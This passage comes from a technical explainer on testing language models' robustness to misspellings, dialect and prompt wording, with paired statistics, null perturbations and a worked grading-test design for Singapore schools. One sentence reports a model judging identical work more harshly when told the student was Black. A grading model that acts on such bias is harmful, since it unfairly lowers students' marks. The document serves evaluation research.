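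Because the amount of fragmentation was similar, the benefit of letter errors can't come only from showing the model more fragmented words. However, only the averages were matched, and individual words may differ a good deal. The results also show what helps during training, not how much of a dialect speaker's trouble with an ordinary model comes from fragmentation.

#### The same letters, different tokens

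Skipping merges can also serve as a control during a test, where the tester gives the model the same text split into different tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with a small invented vocabulary in which *revolution* can be one token, four (*re*, *v*, *ol*, *ution*) or ten single letters. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* calls such a change "unusually clean" because it doesn't alter the wording, grammar or meaning.

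Splitting tokens alone seems to do limited harm. Steger and colleagues made three splits for every original token, which would make the sequence about four times as long. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six general multiple-choice tests. It lost 11.5 points on a game about the letters inside words, where the split matters more. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.8 on a Chinese knowledge test with its usual tokens and 74.2 when each character was tokenized separately.

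Models appear to learn this tolerance. *Emergent retokenization symmetry* compared OLMo-2 7B's internal state for the usual tokens with its state for alternative ones throughout training. The difference shrank but did not disappear, and in the final layer it grew. Typos introduced at the same rate showed a similar pattern.

### Subtracting the control

Suppose the shop tests its system on a thousand messages and uses split words as the control. All the figures in this example are invented:

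| Version of the messages | Accuracy | Drop from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | – |
| Misspelled | 84% | 6 points |
| Correctly spelled, with the same words split into as many tokens | 86% | 4 points |

The estimate of what the misspelling does beyond splitting the word is 6 − 4 = 2 points. In symbols, with A for accuracy,

specific effect = (A_clean − A_misspelled) − (A_clean − A_control) = A_control − A_misspelled

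The clean score cancels out, so the subtraction compares the control with the misspelled messages. A 2-point remainder is small enough to need error bars, which the next section covers.

The subtraction assumes that the control has the side effect and does no other harm. If the tester had disturbed the tokens by deleting words instead, the control's drop would include the effect of the lost information, and subtracting it would understate the harm of misspelling. If the control's drop were 8 points, the result would be −2, which wouldn't mean that misspelling helps.

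It also assumes that splitting harms a misspelled word as much as a correct one. This is doubtful, since *re*, *v*, *ol* and *ution* still spell *revolution*, while *hel* and *te* don't spell *heute*. Some of the 2 points may come from pieces that mislead the model, and a tester could count that effect as part of either tokenisation or spelling. The control matches only the number of pieces, so the report should describe it that way.

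### Crossing two dimensions

A crossed design tests every combination of two changes. Here is one for spelling and verb endings, again with invented accuracies:

| | Correct spelling | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard verb endings | 90% | 84% |
| Missing verb endings | 87% | 83% |

Misspelling lowers the score by 6 points when the verb endings are standard and by 4 when they are missing, an average of 5. Missing endings lower the score by 3 points when the spelling is correct and by 1 when it is not, an average of 2. If the two losses added up, messages with both errors would score 90 − 6 − 3 = 81%. They score 83%, so the interaction is 2 points.

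Liu and colleagues used such a design to test typing errors and learner English, and there too the combined loss was usually smaller than the sum of the separate losses. This may be because some messages fail with either error alone, so they count in both separate losses but only once in the combined loss.

The four versions are comparable only if the misspelling is the same in both rows and the verb ending is the same in both columns. The program should therefore choose a different word for each operation before it makes any edits. This also excludes edits that belong to both dimensions. Each added dimension doubles the number of versions, so five dimensions need 32.

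A tester can also cross a dimension with one of its side effects. With spelling and token count, the four versions would be correct words in one token, correct words in several, misspelled words in one, and misspelled words in several. But few misspellings are a single token, and those that are, like *teh*, are mostly ones that were common in the tokeniser's training text. The single-token misspellings would therefore be unusually familiar, and the design would replace token count with familiarity as a confound.

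### Regression on measured side effects

When no suitable control exists, the tester can record the side effects of every perturbed example and adjust for them afterwards. The usual tool is linear regression, which fits an equation such as

drop = a + b·m + c·t

where m is 1 for a misspelled message and 0 for a re-inflected one, and t is the number of tokens the edit added. The coefficient c estimates the harm per added token. The coefficient b estimates how much worse misspelling is than re-inflection when both add the same number of tokens. The tester can include further terms for length, word frequency and the number of altered words.

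Take these invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Tokens added | Misspelled | Re-inflected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |

The equation fits exactly with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2. Suppose 10% of the misspellings add no tokens, 20% add one and 70% add two, while the shares for the re-inflections are 70%, 20% and 10%. The average drop is then 5.2 points for misspellings and 1.8 for re-inflections. The extra tokens account for 2.4 points of that 3.4-point gap, which leaves 1 point.

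In real data, hardly any inflections may add two tokens, in which case the estimate for that row depends on the assumption of a straight line rather than on evidence. If token count and word frequency rise and fall together, the regression can't reliably separate their effects. It also can't adjust for anything the tester didn't measure. Tao and colleagues found that word edits did three times the damage of character edits at an equal token disturbance, which suggests that token count misses much of what makes an edit harmful. Varying a side effect deliberately, as they did with runs of characters, gives stronger evidence than adjusting for variation that happens to occur.

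### When subtraction removes a real harm

All these methods can leave out harm that customers actually suffer. If misspellings harm a system mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, subtracting the effect of the tokens removes most of the measured harm, but a customer who writes *deliverd* can't choose how the tokeniser splits it. In the shop's example, accuracy is 6 points lower for people who misspell, and a report that gave only the 2-point remainder would hide most of that gap.

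The 6 points are the total effect, which includes every path from the misspelling to the wrong answer. The shop needs this figure to decide whether to deploy the system, compare two suppliers, or check whether some customers get worse service than others. The supplier is still responsible for the poor service even if 4 of the 6 points come from the tokeniser.

Given this control, 2 of the 6 points are specific to the dimension. Separating them from the 4 points that come from splitting helps with diagnosis. Steger and colleagues found that a smaller Llama model kept its accuracy under random splits after further training on randomly split text. In the shop's case, such training addresses the 4 points and might do nothing for the other 2. A spelling corrector that restored the right word would address all 6, but it could also introduce errors by changing names and product codes.

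A side effect belongs in the total only if it would also occur when a user made the same error. Extra tokens qualify, because the tokeniser treats *deliverd* the same way whether a customer or a program misspelled it. The tidied spaces in Tao and colleagues' word deletion would not occur with a user's error, and neither would a phrase that a rewriting model added while imitating a dialect. These come from the way the tester built the examples, and the tester should remove or match them whether the test is for deployment or diagnosis.

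The number of altered words can be part of the dimension under test or a side effect of the edit, depending on the question. If customers misspell one word in ten but leave out one article in fifty, a test of the total effect on customers should keep those rates, because the higher frequency of misspellings contributes to that effect. To learn whether the system has more trouble with a misspelled word than with a missing article, the tester should alter one word per message in both cases.

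It isn't clear how much of the harm from misspelling is due to changes in tokenisation. Tao and colleagues gave the same further training to three models with ordinary tokenisers and to CANINE, which reads single characters instead of splitting words into tokens. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 53% on average. CANINE's loss was about a third smaller, but its different architecture and original training may account for some of the gap.

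Altıntaş and colleagues controlled for such differences by training 14 language models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenisers. Each had about a billion parameters. They tested the models on simple questions that native speakers had altered by hand. When English questions contained typos, scanning errors or similar damage, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy on the unaltered questions, and the model that reads single bytes lost 14%. In the other four languages, the average loss was 21%, and the byte model lost 18%.

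The model that used TokenMonster, a tokeniser with only 32,000 English tokens, did best, losing 10% in English and 18% in the other languages. The average number of tokens per word didn't explain the differences between models. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster helps by tokenising each word more consistently, for instance with or without a space in front. They didn't vary one property of the tokenisers at a time, which they say would require a separate study.

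These results make it unlikely that tokenisation accounts for most of the harm from misspelling, at least in English. They are compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that the tokeniser explains much of the difference between models, because the tokeniser can explain why some models lose more performance than others without explaining most of the loss common to all of them.

The shop can measure the total effect on any system, because it needs only messages and answers. Splitting correct words into chosen tokens requires access to the model's token input, which commercial services generally don't provide. With a closed system, the shop could still run the regression if the developer publishes the tokeniser. If not, it could try the split-word control on an open model, but the result might not carry over to the system its customers use.

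## Separating the dimension from random variation in the scores

The split-word control left 2 points of harm that misspelling could account for, a figure based on a thousand messages run once each. The shop would have got a different figure with another thousand messages, another random draw of misspellings, different wording in the system's instructions, or a second run of the same inputs. Before attributing a small difference to the dimension, a tester needs to know how much each of these changes the score by itself.

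### Comparing each message with its own source

Some messages are harder than others. If the shop tested clean messages from one week and misspelled messages from the next, a batch of easy messages in either week would look like an effect of spelling. Comparing each misspelled message with its clean original avoids this, because both contain the same request.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the error of a paired comparison. Let d be the score on a perturbed example minus the score on its source. With n source examples, the standard error of the average difference is

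SE = √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) = Var(clean) + Var(perturbed) − 2 Cov(clean, perturbed)

The covariance measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together. A message that is hard when clean is usually hard when misspelled, so the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two typical models on a test of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, the difference between their scores must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects even larger reductions when the two things compared are very similar, as they are when one system reads two versions of a message.

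### A net loss of half a point

Suppose the shop misspells 1,000 messages. The system's answer goes from right to wrong on 50 of them and from wrong to right on 45, so accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The difference d is −1 for 50 messages, +1 for 45 and 0 for the other 905. Its mean is −5/1,000 = −0.005, and the mean of its squares is 95/1,000 = 0.095. The variance is therefore 0.095 − 0.005² = 0.094975, and

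SE = √(0.094975 / 1,000) = 0.0097, or 0.97 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.4. If accuracy was 85.0% before and 84.5% after, an unpaired calculation would have given a standard error of 1.6 points.

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If misspelling makes the system neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. With b flips from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

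χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 5² / 95 = 0.26

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.61, so chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 61% of the time. With 95 flips, the split would have to be at least 58 to 37 to be significant. With a couple of dozen flips or fewer, the tester should calculate the exact coin-toss probability.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check whether Claude Opus 4.5 did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Across 83,870 questions, the model answered 3,413 correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 correctly only without it. That gives a χ² of 788, which is far too large to be due to chance.

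The standard error depends on how many messages flipped each way, not just on the net difference. If 40 messages flipped one way and 20 the other, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the shop's 2-point remainder would be significant. If 110 flipped one way and 90 the other, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the same remainder could easily be due to chance.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that misspelling is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which require the tester to set the largest acceptable difference in advance. If the shop accepts a loss of up to 2 points, the half-point result doesn't pass, because its interval includes larger losses.

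### When to report net change and when to report flips

Tran found a similar pattern with confusable words, such as *off* for *of*. They barely changed accuracy on any model, yet about 50 answers changed on each. The average loss of 0.85 points mentioned earlier is about 10 of the 1,172 answers. If 50 answers flipped, roughly 30 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

The net change measures how many more customers will get a wrong answer, so the shop can use it to decide whether misspellings make the service worse overall. Flips show how much individual answers depend on the spelling. A customer who is refused a refund because of a typo is not helped when another customer's typo produces a correct answer. Flips also give developers specific cases to examine. Flips in each direction should be reported separately, since 95 flips could mean a net loss of 95 correct answers, a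 net gain of 95, or anything in between.

Counting flips misses changes from one wrong answer to another. The tester also can't attribute flips to spelling without knowing how many answers would have changed even if the spelling had stayed the same.

### Why identical inputs get different answers

Testers often try to remove random variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models this way on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters still had a standard deviation of 9 points on a set of competition maths problems and 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems.

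They attribute the variation to rounding. A computer rounds its result after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of its reasoning can then diverge too. In one of their examples, *know* led *have* by 49.75% to 43.91% on one configuration, but *have* led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation.

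Customers of a commercial service usually can't control this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together, and that the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the calculations. The shop's result may therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because doing so changes the system under test. It can also make the scores less steady. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The shop should test at the temperature its customers will get and run each input several times.

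### The null perturbation

A null perturbation runs the system again on the unchanged input. Any flips it produces are unrelated to the dimension under test, so they show how many flips to expect from the system's own instability.

That number varies widely between systems. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares coding assistants with and without a simulated user who gives feedback after a failed first attempt. The first attempts were set up identically in both conditions and used temperature zero, but their results still differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), a higher rate than the 9.5% in the shop's misspelling test. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 short function-calling tasks ten times each, and only one, three or four tasks ever changed result, depending on the model. A tester therefore has to measure instability on the system and task at hand.

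Suppose the shop reruns its 1,000 clean messages and 40 answers flip, 21 one way and 19 the other. Misspelling produced 95 flips, about 55 more than we would expect from a rerun alone. The net loss of 0.5 points is still indistinguishable from zero. The shop could reasonably conclude that misspelling changes some answers without clearly making the service worse.

A single rerun is also subject to chance. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) warns against comparing an effect of 2.2 points with a single rerun that happened to move the score by 2.23. The effect should instead be compared with a change so large that reruns would rarely produce it, which must be estimated from several reruns or calculated as a threshold.

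Scores on the perturbed messages may also vary more between runs than scores on the clean ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran its baselines three times and most of its modified systems once, which required assuming that both varied equally. A tester can check whether this holds for clean and perturbed messages by rerunning some of the perturbed ones as well.

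#### Why worst-case tests need it most

A worst-case test gives an unstable system many chances to fail. Suppose the shop's system gets any clean message wrong 2% of the time, independently on each run, and the test tries 20 misspellings of each message:

| Input | Failure rate per run | Runs per message | Messages with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 1 | 98.0% |
| Clean (null perturbation) | 2% | 20 | 66.8% |
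| Misspelled, with no effect on the system | 2% | 20 | 66.8% |
| Misspelled, with a small effect | 3% | 20 | 54.4% |

A tester who ran the clean messages only once would report that misspelling lowered the score by 31 points, even when it had no effect. For the null perturbation, the tester has to run each clean message once for each candidate the test tries, here 20 times, and keep the lowest score. The comparison then correctly shows no loss in the third row and a 12-point loss in the fourth. The size of that loss still depends on the number of candidates.

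The tester can also rerun each failing input that the search found several times, along with the original input it was made from. If the system gets a misspelled message wrong on one run in ten and the clean message wrong equally often, the search found a message that the system handles inconsistently rather than a harmful misspelling.

If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the null perturbation produces no flips, so any flip must come from the edit. The flip may still be a reaction to a side effect of the edit, and only a matched control can show whether it is.

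### Brittlebench and the share of variance due to the prompt

Romanou and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the way a question is written. They applied 15 kinds of perturbation to six multiple-choice benchmarks. These included typos, missing common words, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (three Llama and three Qwen3).

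Their method scores each answer Y as 1 or 0 and splits its variance into two parts. D stands for the question and P for the version of the prompt:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The part labelled task difficulty is the variance between questions after averaging over all versions. The part labelled prompt sensitivity is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. Suppose a model answers four versions of four questions:

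| Question | Versions answered correctly | Average | Variance between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the four averages is 0.172 and the average variance between versions is 0.0625, so the prompt accounts for 27% of the total variance of 0.234. Romanou and colleagues report that it accounts for about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

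The prompt can account for a large share of the variance even when a model loses little accuracy. If a model answered 99% of the versions of every question correctly, the questions would all be equally difficult for it and the prompt would account for all the variance. On both MMLU and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), the prompt accounts for more than half the variance, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to many models having reached similar levels of competence.

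The shares also include run-to-run variation, because the researchers ran each version only once. They assume this variation is negligible but acknowledge that they can't measure it separately, especially for commercial models, and call their figures an upper bound. With several null perturbations per question, they could have subtracted it.

#### Lost accuracy and changed rankings

The paper's abstract gives the largest loss of accuracy as 12%, the figure Tran cites, but its conclusion gives about 21%. The detailed results support the higher figure and include a larger loss. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered the smallest Llama model's average score from 43.5% to 21.9%. One Qwen model lost 27 points from the same change when the prompt included worked examples.

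Typos lowered GPT-5's average from 74.0% to 64.7% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.6% to 74.4%. The typos were heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of getting one, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. For the most harmful perturbation in each group, the researchers calculated a confidence interval by resampling the six benchmarks. The interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point loss from typos runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points, so the loss on a seventh benchmark could be quite different.

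Romanou and colleagues found that rankings changed in 63% of cases after a single perturbation. Tran describes this as a reversal between two models, but the figure counts any change in the order of the six open models. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in any of them changes the ranking. If pairs swapped independently, a chance of about 6% per pair would produce the 63%. Some of the models also had similar scores to begin with. In Romanou and colleagues' main results, the two smaller Qwen models were 1.1 points apart on clean prompts. The paper doesn't report how often the ranking would change with another sample of questions, so the perturbations may not account for all of the 63%.

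### Averaging over the wording of the instructions

Even when the customer's message is unchanged, the shop has to choose how to word the instructions around it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that harmless changes in prompt formatting typically moved accuracy by 7.5 points, and in one case by 76.

Chen and colleagues compared four harmless variants of each request, such as one with a general reminder to use the available tools. Each model's overall accuracy stayed within about 2 points, but the tasks it got right changed. They conclude that wording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. However, they measure wording by the standard deviation of differences on single tasks, and reruns by the standard deviation of differences in the average over 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller. Multiplying the rerun figures by √150 puts them on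 roughly the same scale. The ratios then become about 5, 1 and 1.4, so wording and rerunning caused similar amounts of variation for two of the three models.

The shop should use the same instructions with the clean and misspelled versions of a message, so that it doesn't count a problem the instructions cause on both versions as a spelling effect. The drop in performance from misspelling can still depend on the instructions. GPT-4o's drop on human-written dialect, for example, changed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The shop should therefore repeat the paired comparison with several sets of instructions.

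Suppose four sets of instructions give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 6 points. The average is 3, with a standard error of 1.1 across sets. With only four sets, the 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the average, from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 6.4. Testing more messages wouldn't narrow it much if the differences come from the instructions. If the shop has already settled on one set, it only needs to measure the loss with that set, but other shops can't infer much from the result.

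### Several seeds, several runs and items with the same source

With only one misspelling per message, an unlucky random seed can make the system look worse than it is. Drawing several misspellings per message reduces this error, and running the system several times on each one reduces the error from variation in its outputs.

Let V_s be the variance of the true effect between source examples, V_d the variance between draws for the same source, and V_r the variance between runs of the same text. If the test has n source examples, m perturbed examples of each and r runs of each perturbed example, and runs each clean message mr times, then

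SE² = (V_s + V_d/m + 2V_r/(mr)) / n

In the shop's test, the null perturbation flipped 4% of the answers, so 2V_r is 0.04. Suppose the rest of the 0.095 consists of V_s = 0.025 and V_d = 0.03. The shop can then compare ways of spending five times the budget:

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, one misspelling each, one run | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 messages, one misspelling each, five runs | 0.79 points |
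| 1,000 messages, five misspellings each, one run | 0.62 points |
| 5,000 messages, one misspelling each, one run | 0.44 points |

New messages reduce the error most, but someone has to find and label them. With a fixed set of messages, new misspellings are more useful than rerunning the old ones.

Five misspelled versions of one message aren't independent items, because if the message is hard to understand, the system may fail on all of them. Golsefid built 4,473 tests from 100 maths problems, or about 45 per problem. Treating them as 4,473 independent results would make the standard error look too small. If each source has m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times what the usual formula gives. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.9 times as large.

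On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points with the usual formula and 1.34 with one that accounted for questions sharing a passage. The easiest remedy is to average the differences for each source example and calculate the error from those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* instead resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, and recalculates the result each time. *evalci* (2026) introduced software that makes such comparisons from a table of individual items instead of two overall scores.

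A developer who retrains a system to handle misspellings also has a training seed to vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only this seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. To show that the new training helped, the developer would need to train several copies of each version with different seeds.

### Testing many dimensions

If the shop tests 20 dimensions that have no effect, each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0025 to count as significant.

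This correction is strict, and alternatives miss fewer real effects. Suppose five dimensions have these p-values:

| Dimension | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Verb endings | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Articles | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Prepositions | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
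| Regional spelling | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's method accepts only misspellings. Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it also accepts verb endings. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts everything down to that row, so it accepts articles too. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, provided the dependence between the tests meets certain conditions. This suits a team looking for problems to investigate, but a public claim that a system fails a particular group needs one of the stricter methods.

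Picking the worst of many results causes the same problem, even when no p-values are computed. The largest of 20 measured losses is probably higher than the true loss, because chance helped make it the largest. The shop can measure that loss again on new messages.

To compare misspellings with prepositions, the shop should subtract one loss from the other for each message and calculate the standard error of the average difference. A loss that is significant only for misspellings doesn't show that they are worse. If the losses are 2.1 points for misspellings and 1.5 for prepositions, each with a standard error of 0.97, only the first is significant, but they differ by just 0.6 points.

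*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found little difference between kinds of perturbation and suggests that they are largely interchangeable sources of noise. If so, separate scores for each dimension would add little. But its examples include replacing spaces with tabs, which is much closer to ordinary formatting than to a user's grammar or dialect. In Brittlebench, the kind of perturbation mattered. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points with typos and 0.8 with quotation marks, while the smallest Llama model lost 9.3 with typos and 21.6 with quotation marks.

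## A test designed from start to finish: grading students' short answers

Tan and colleagues show how a tester chooses dimensions by imagining that Singapore's education ministry is drawing up reliability requirements for every system that grades students' answers. They identify the people affected, the dimensions to vary and the response expected from the grader. The ministry would still have to turn each dimension into a test.

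Schools in Singapore use English to teach every subject except languages, but many students speak something else at home, such as Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The country also has a prestige and a colloquial variety of English, and people fluent in the prestige variety tend to have higher socioeconomic status. A science grader that marks down unusual grammar would therefore harm poorer students and those who speak English as a second language the most. One that marks down misspellings could penalise dyslexic students. The marks can decide whether a student gets into a university course.

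Tan and colleagues would have teachers, linguists and computer scientists set the requirements, together with student unions or focus groups of students.

### What each grader should do

Modern systems often grade content and language separately, so Tan and colleagues list expected responses for each. The table follows their lists, except for the row on wrong facts, which is based on the same reasoning.

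| Change to the answer | Content grader | Grammar grader |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled word that isn't a key term | Same mark | Same mark |
| Grammatical error in the expected variety of English | Same mark, if the answer is still valid | Lower mark |
| Word order carried over from a first language | Same mark, if the answer is still valid | Lower mark, if it is an error in the expected variety |
| Longer answer or simpler vocabulary | Same mark | Same mark |
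| Sign of the student's ethnicity or gender | Same mark | Same mark |
| Correct fact replaced by a wrong one | Lower mark | Same mark |

Key terms are an exception because a change in spelling can change the answer. If a biology question asks for *meiosis* and the student writes *mitosis*, the student has named a different process.

A grader can also judge the same grammar differently depending on the student's stated race. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how language models score short answers, gives an example in which a model found "several" spelling and grammar errors in a piece of work when told that the student was white, and "numerous" ones in the same work when told that the student was Black.

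### Why a grammar grader needs two tests

A grammar grader must pass both an invariance test and a sensitivity test, which checks that grammatical errors lower the mark, before we can conclude that it responds to grammar in particular. A grader that gives every answer full marks will pass any invariance test, and one that deducts a mark whenever a word looks odd will pass a sensitivity test.

Language models may not separate grammar from spelling. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) took 26 high-scoring answers from a Taiwanese test of English and had a language model damage one quality at a time. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the grammar version and "Three tuors will be given" in the spelling version. They then compared each grading model's internal states for the original and damaged answers to get a direction for each quality.

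Next, they pushed the models along these directions during grading. If a model handled grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. Across 25 open models and all the qualities, the matching direction raised scores by 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, which is less than 2% of the matching direction's effect. These were base models that agreed only modestly with human raters, so models trained to grade may do better.

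The edits didn't perfectly isolate each quality either. Two trained raters correctly named the damaged quality in all 104 altered answers, but Huang and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out other changes. The versions with damaged spelling also contained punctuation errors.

Comparing a model's marks with human marks can't replace the two tests. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that language models often marked grammar more harshly than people did. Their best model marked 6,482 essays by English learners on six traits, five of them about language, and averaged 0.66 points below the human marks on a five-point scale. Nobody altered the essays, so the models may have been reacting to misspellings or anything else that tends to accompany poor grammar.

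Both tests depend on which variety of English the exercise asks for. A grader that deducts a mark for "The plant need water" is right if the exercise asks for the prestige variety, but it fails an invariance test if the exercise asks for a conversation in Colloquial Singapore English.

### A test for dropped verb endings

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether a content grader rejects correct science answers because the student left the *-s* off verbs such as *absorbs*. The design and all its figures are invented.

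The ministry collects correct one-mark answers, each from a different student and to a different question. Teachers restore any missing endings, so that every clean answer has all of them. The program then makes two altered versions of each:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | The leaf absorbs light and makes glucose, which gives the plant energy. |
| Dropped endings | The leaf absorb light and makes glucose, which give the plant energy. |
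| Misspelling control | The leaf absrbs light and makes glucose, which gves the plant energy. |

An eligible site is a present-tense verb with a third-person singular subject and an ending that the program can remove. Four kinds of verb are excluded:

- *Is* and *has*, because their other forms involve more than a missing ending.
- Verbs such as *cuts* and *puts*, because "The student cut the wire" is correct in the past tense.
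- Verbs whose subject could be plural, because "The sheep eat grass" is correct too.
- Key terms in the marking scheme, such as *evaporates*, because the control would misspell them.

While restoring the endings, the teachers found that students who drop them do so at 40% of eligible sites. The program therefore drops each ending with probability 0.4 and draws again if it drops none. An answer with three sites loses 1.5 endings on average. The verdict will apply to answers with at least one missing ending.

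The average-case test uses one such draw per answer. An answer with three sites has only 2³ − 1 = 7 possible perturbed examples, so the worst-case test can try them all. It uses only the 400 answers with exactly three sites, to keep the search budget equal.

The misspelling control deletes the same number of letters from the same verbs but keeps their endings. It excludes deletions that produce another real word, such as *lies* from *lives*. The control matches the number and place of the edits but probably splits the text into more tokens, because a string such as *absrbs* will usually have more tokens than *absorb*.

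Teachers then mark the altered answers for content. These are mixed with clean ones, and the teachers don't see the originals. They reject an answer if the edit has made it invalid or unclear, which leaves 1,000 answers. The ministry also adds 300 wrong answers, because a grader that accepts everything would otherwise pass.

The instructions to the grader stay the same throughout. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, show how much instructions can matter. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities, using 27 versions of the instructions. At each university, the best combination of model and instructions had a typical error 4 to 5 points smaller than the worst, on a percentage scale. They chose the best and worst after seeing the results, so the gap is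 probably smaller on new essays. If schools will write their own instructions, the ministry should repeat its test with a sample of those instructions.

For the null perturbation, the grader marks the clean answers again, once for the average-case test and seven times for the worst-case test.

The ministry and the student representatives agree in advance on a maximum average loss of 2 percentage points. On a paper with 50 one-mark questions, a student would lose one mark at that rate if every answer were correct and had a dropped ending. A grader passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 2 points and fails if the whole interval is above 2. In the worst-case test, the whole interval for the loss beyond the null perturbation must be below 5 points.

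### Three verdicts

Here are invented average-case results for three content graders, each tested on the 1,000 correct answers:

| Grader | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | 95% interval | Flips on rerun | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 14 | 4.8 points | 3.1 to 6.5 | 17 | Fail |
| B | 12 | 9 | 0.3 points | −0.6 to 1.2 | 19 | Pass |
| C | 45 | 27 | 1.8 points | 0.1 to 3.5 | 61 | Open |

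All three rejected at least 97% of the wrong answers, with or without the endings.

Grader A fails on its total loss, and the control helps its developer find the cause. The grader lost 1.6 points when the same verbs were misspelled, and 3.2 points more than that when their endings were dropped, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.9 for the difference. Extra tokens probably don't explain the difference, since the misspelled verbs usually had more tokens than the verbs with dropped endings. The developer should look at how the grader treats verb forms, and a spelling corrector probably won't solve the problem.

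Grader B's 21 flips are about as many as a rerun produces. In the worst-case test, it accepted 364 of the 400 clean answers on all seven runs, and it accepted all seven perturbed versions for 358 of the answers. The loss is 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 3.8, so Grader B passes this test too.

Grader C's loss is statistically significant, but the test can't establish whether it is above or below the 2 points the ministry allows. Most of its 72 flips could come from its own instability, since a rerun alone produced 61. Running every version five times would narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 2.7 points if the average loss stayed at 1.8, but that interval still includes 2. With single runs, it would take almost 70,000 answers to bring the upper end below 2. The ministry therefore needs a rule for this case, such as having teachers check the answers Grader C rejects until its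 developer has made it more stable.

The same altered answers can test grammar graders, but with different expected responses. Suppose the ministry requires the mark to fall for at least 90% of answers with dropped endings and for at most 5% of those with misspellings. These results are also invented:

| Grader | Mark fell with dropped endings | Mark fell with misspellings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
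| D | 94% | 3% | Pass |
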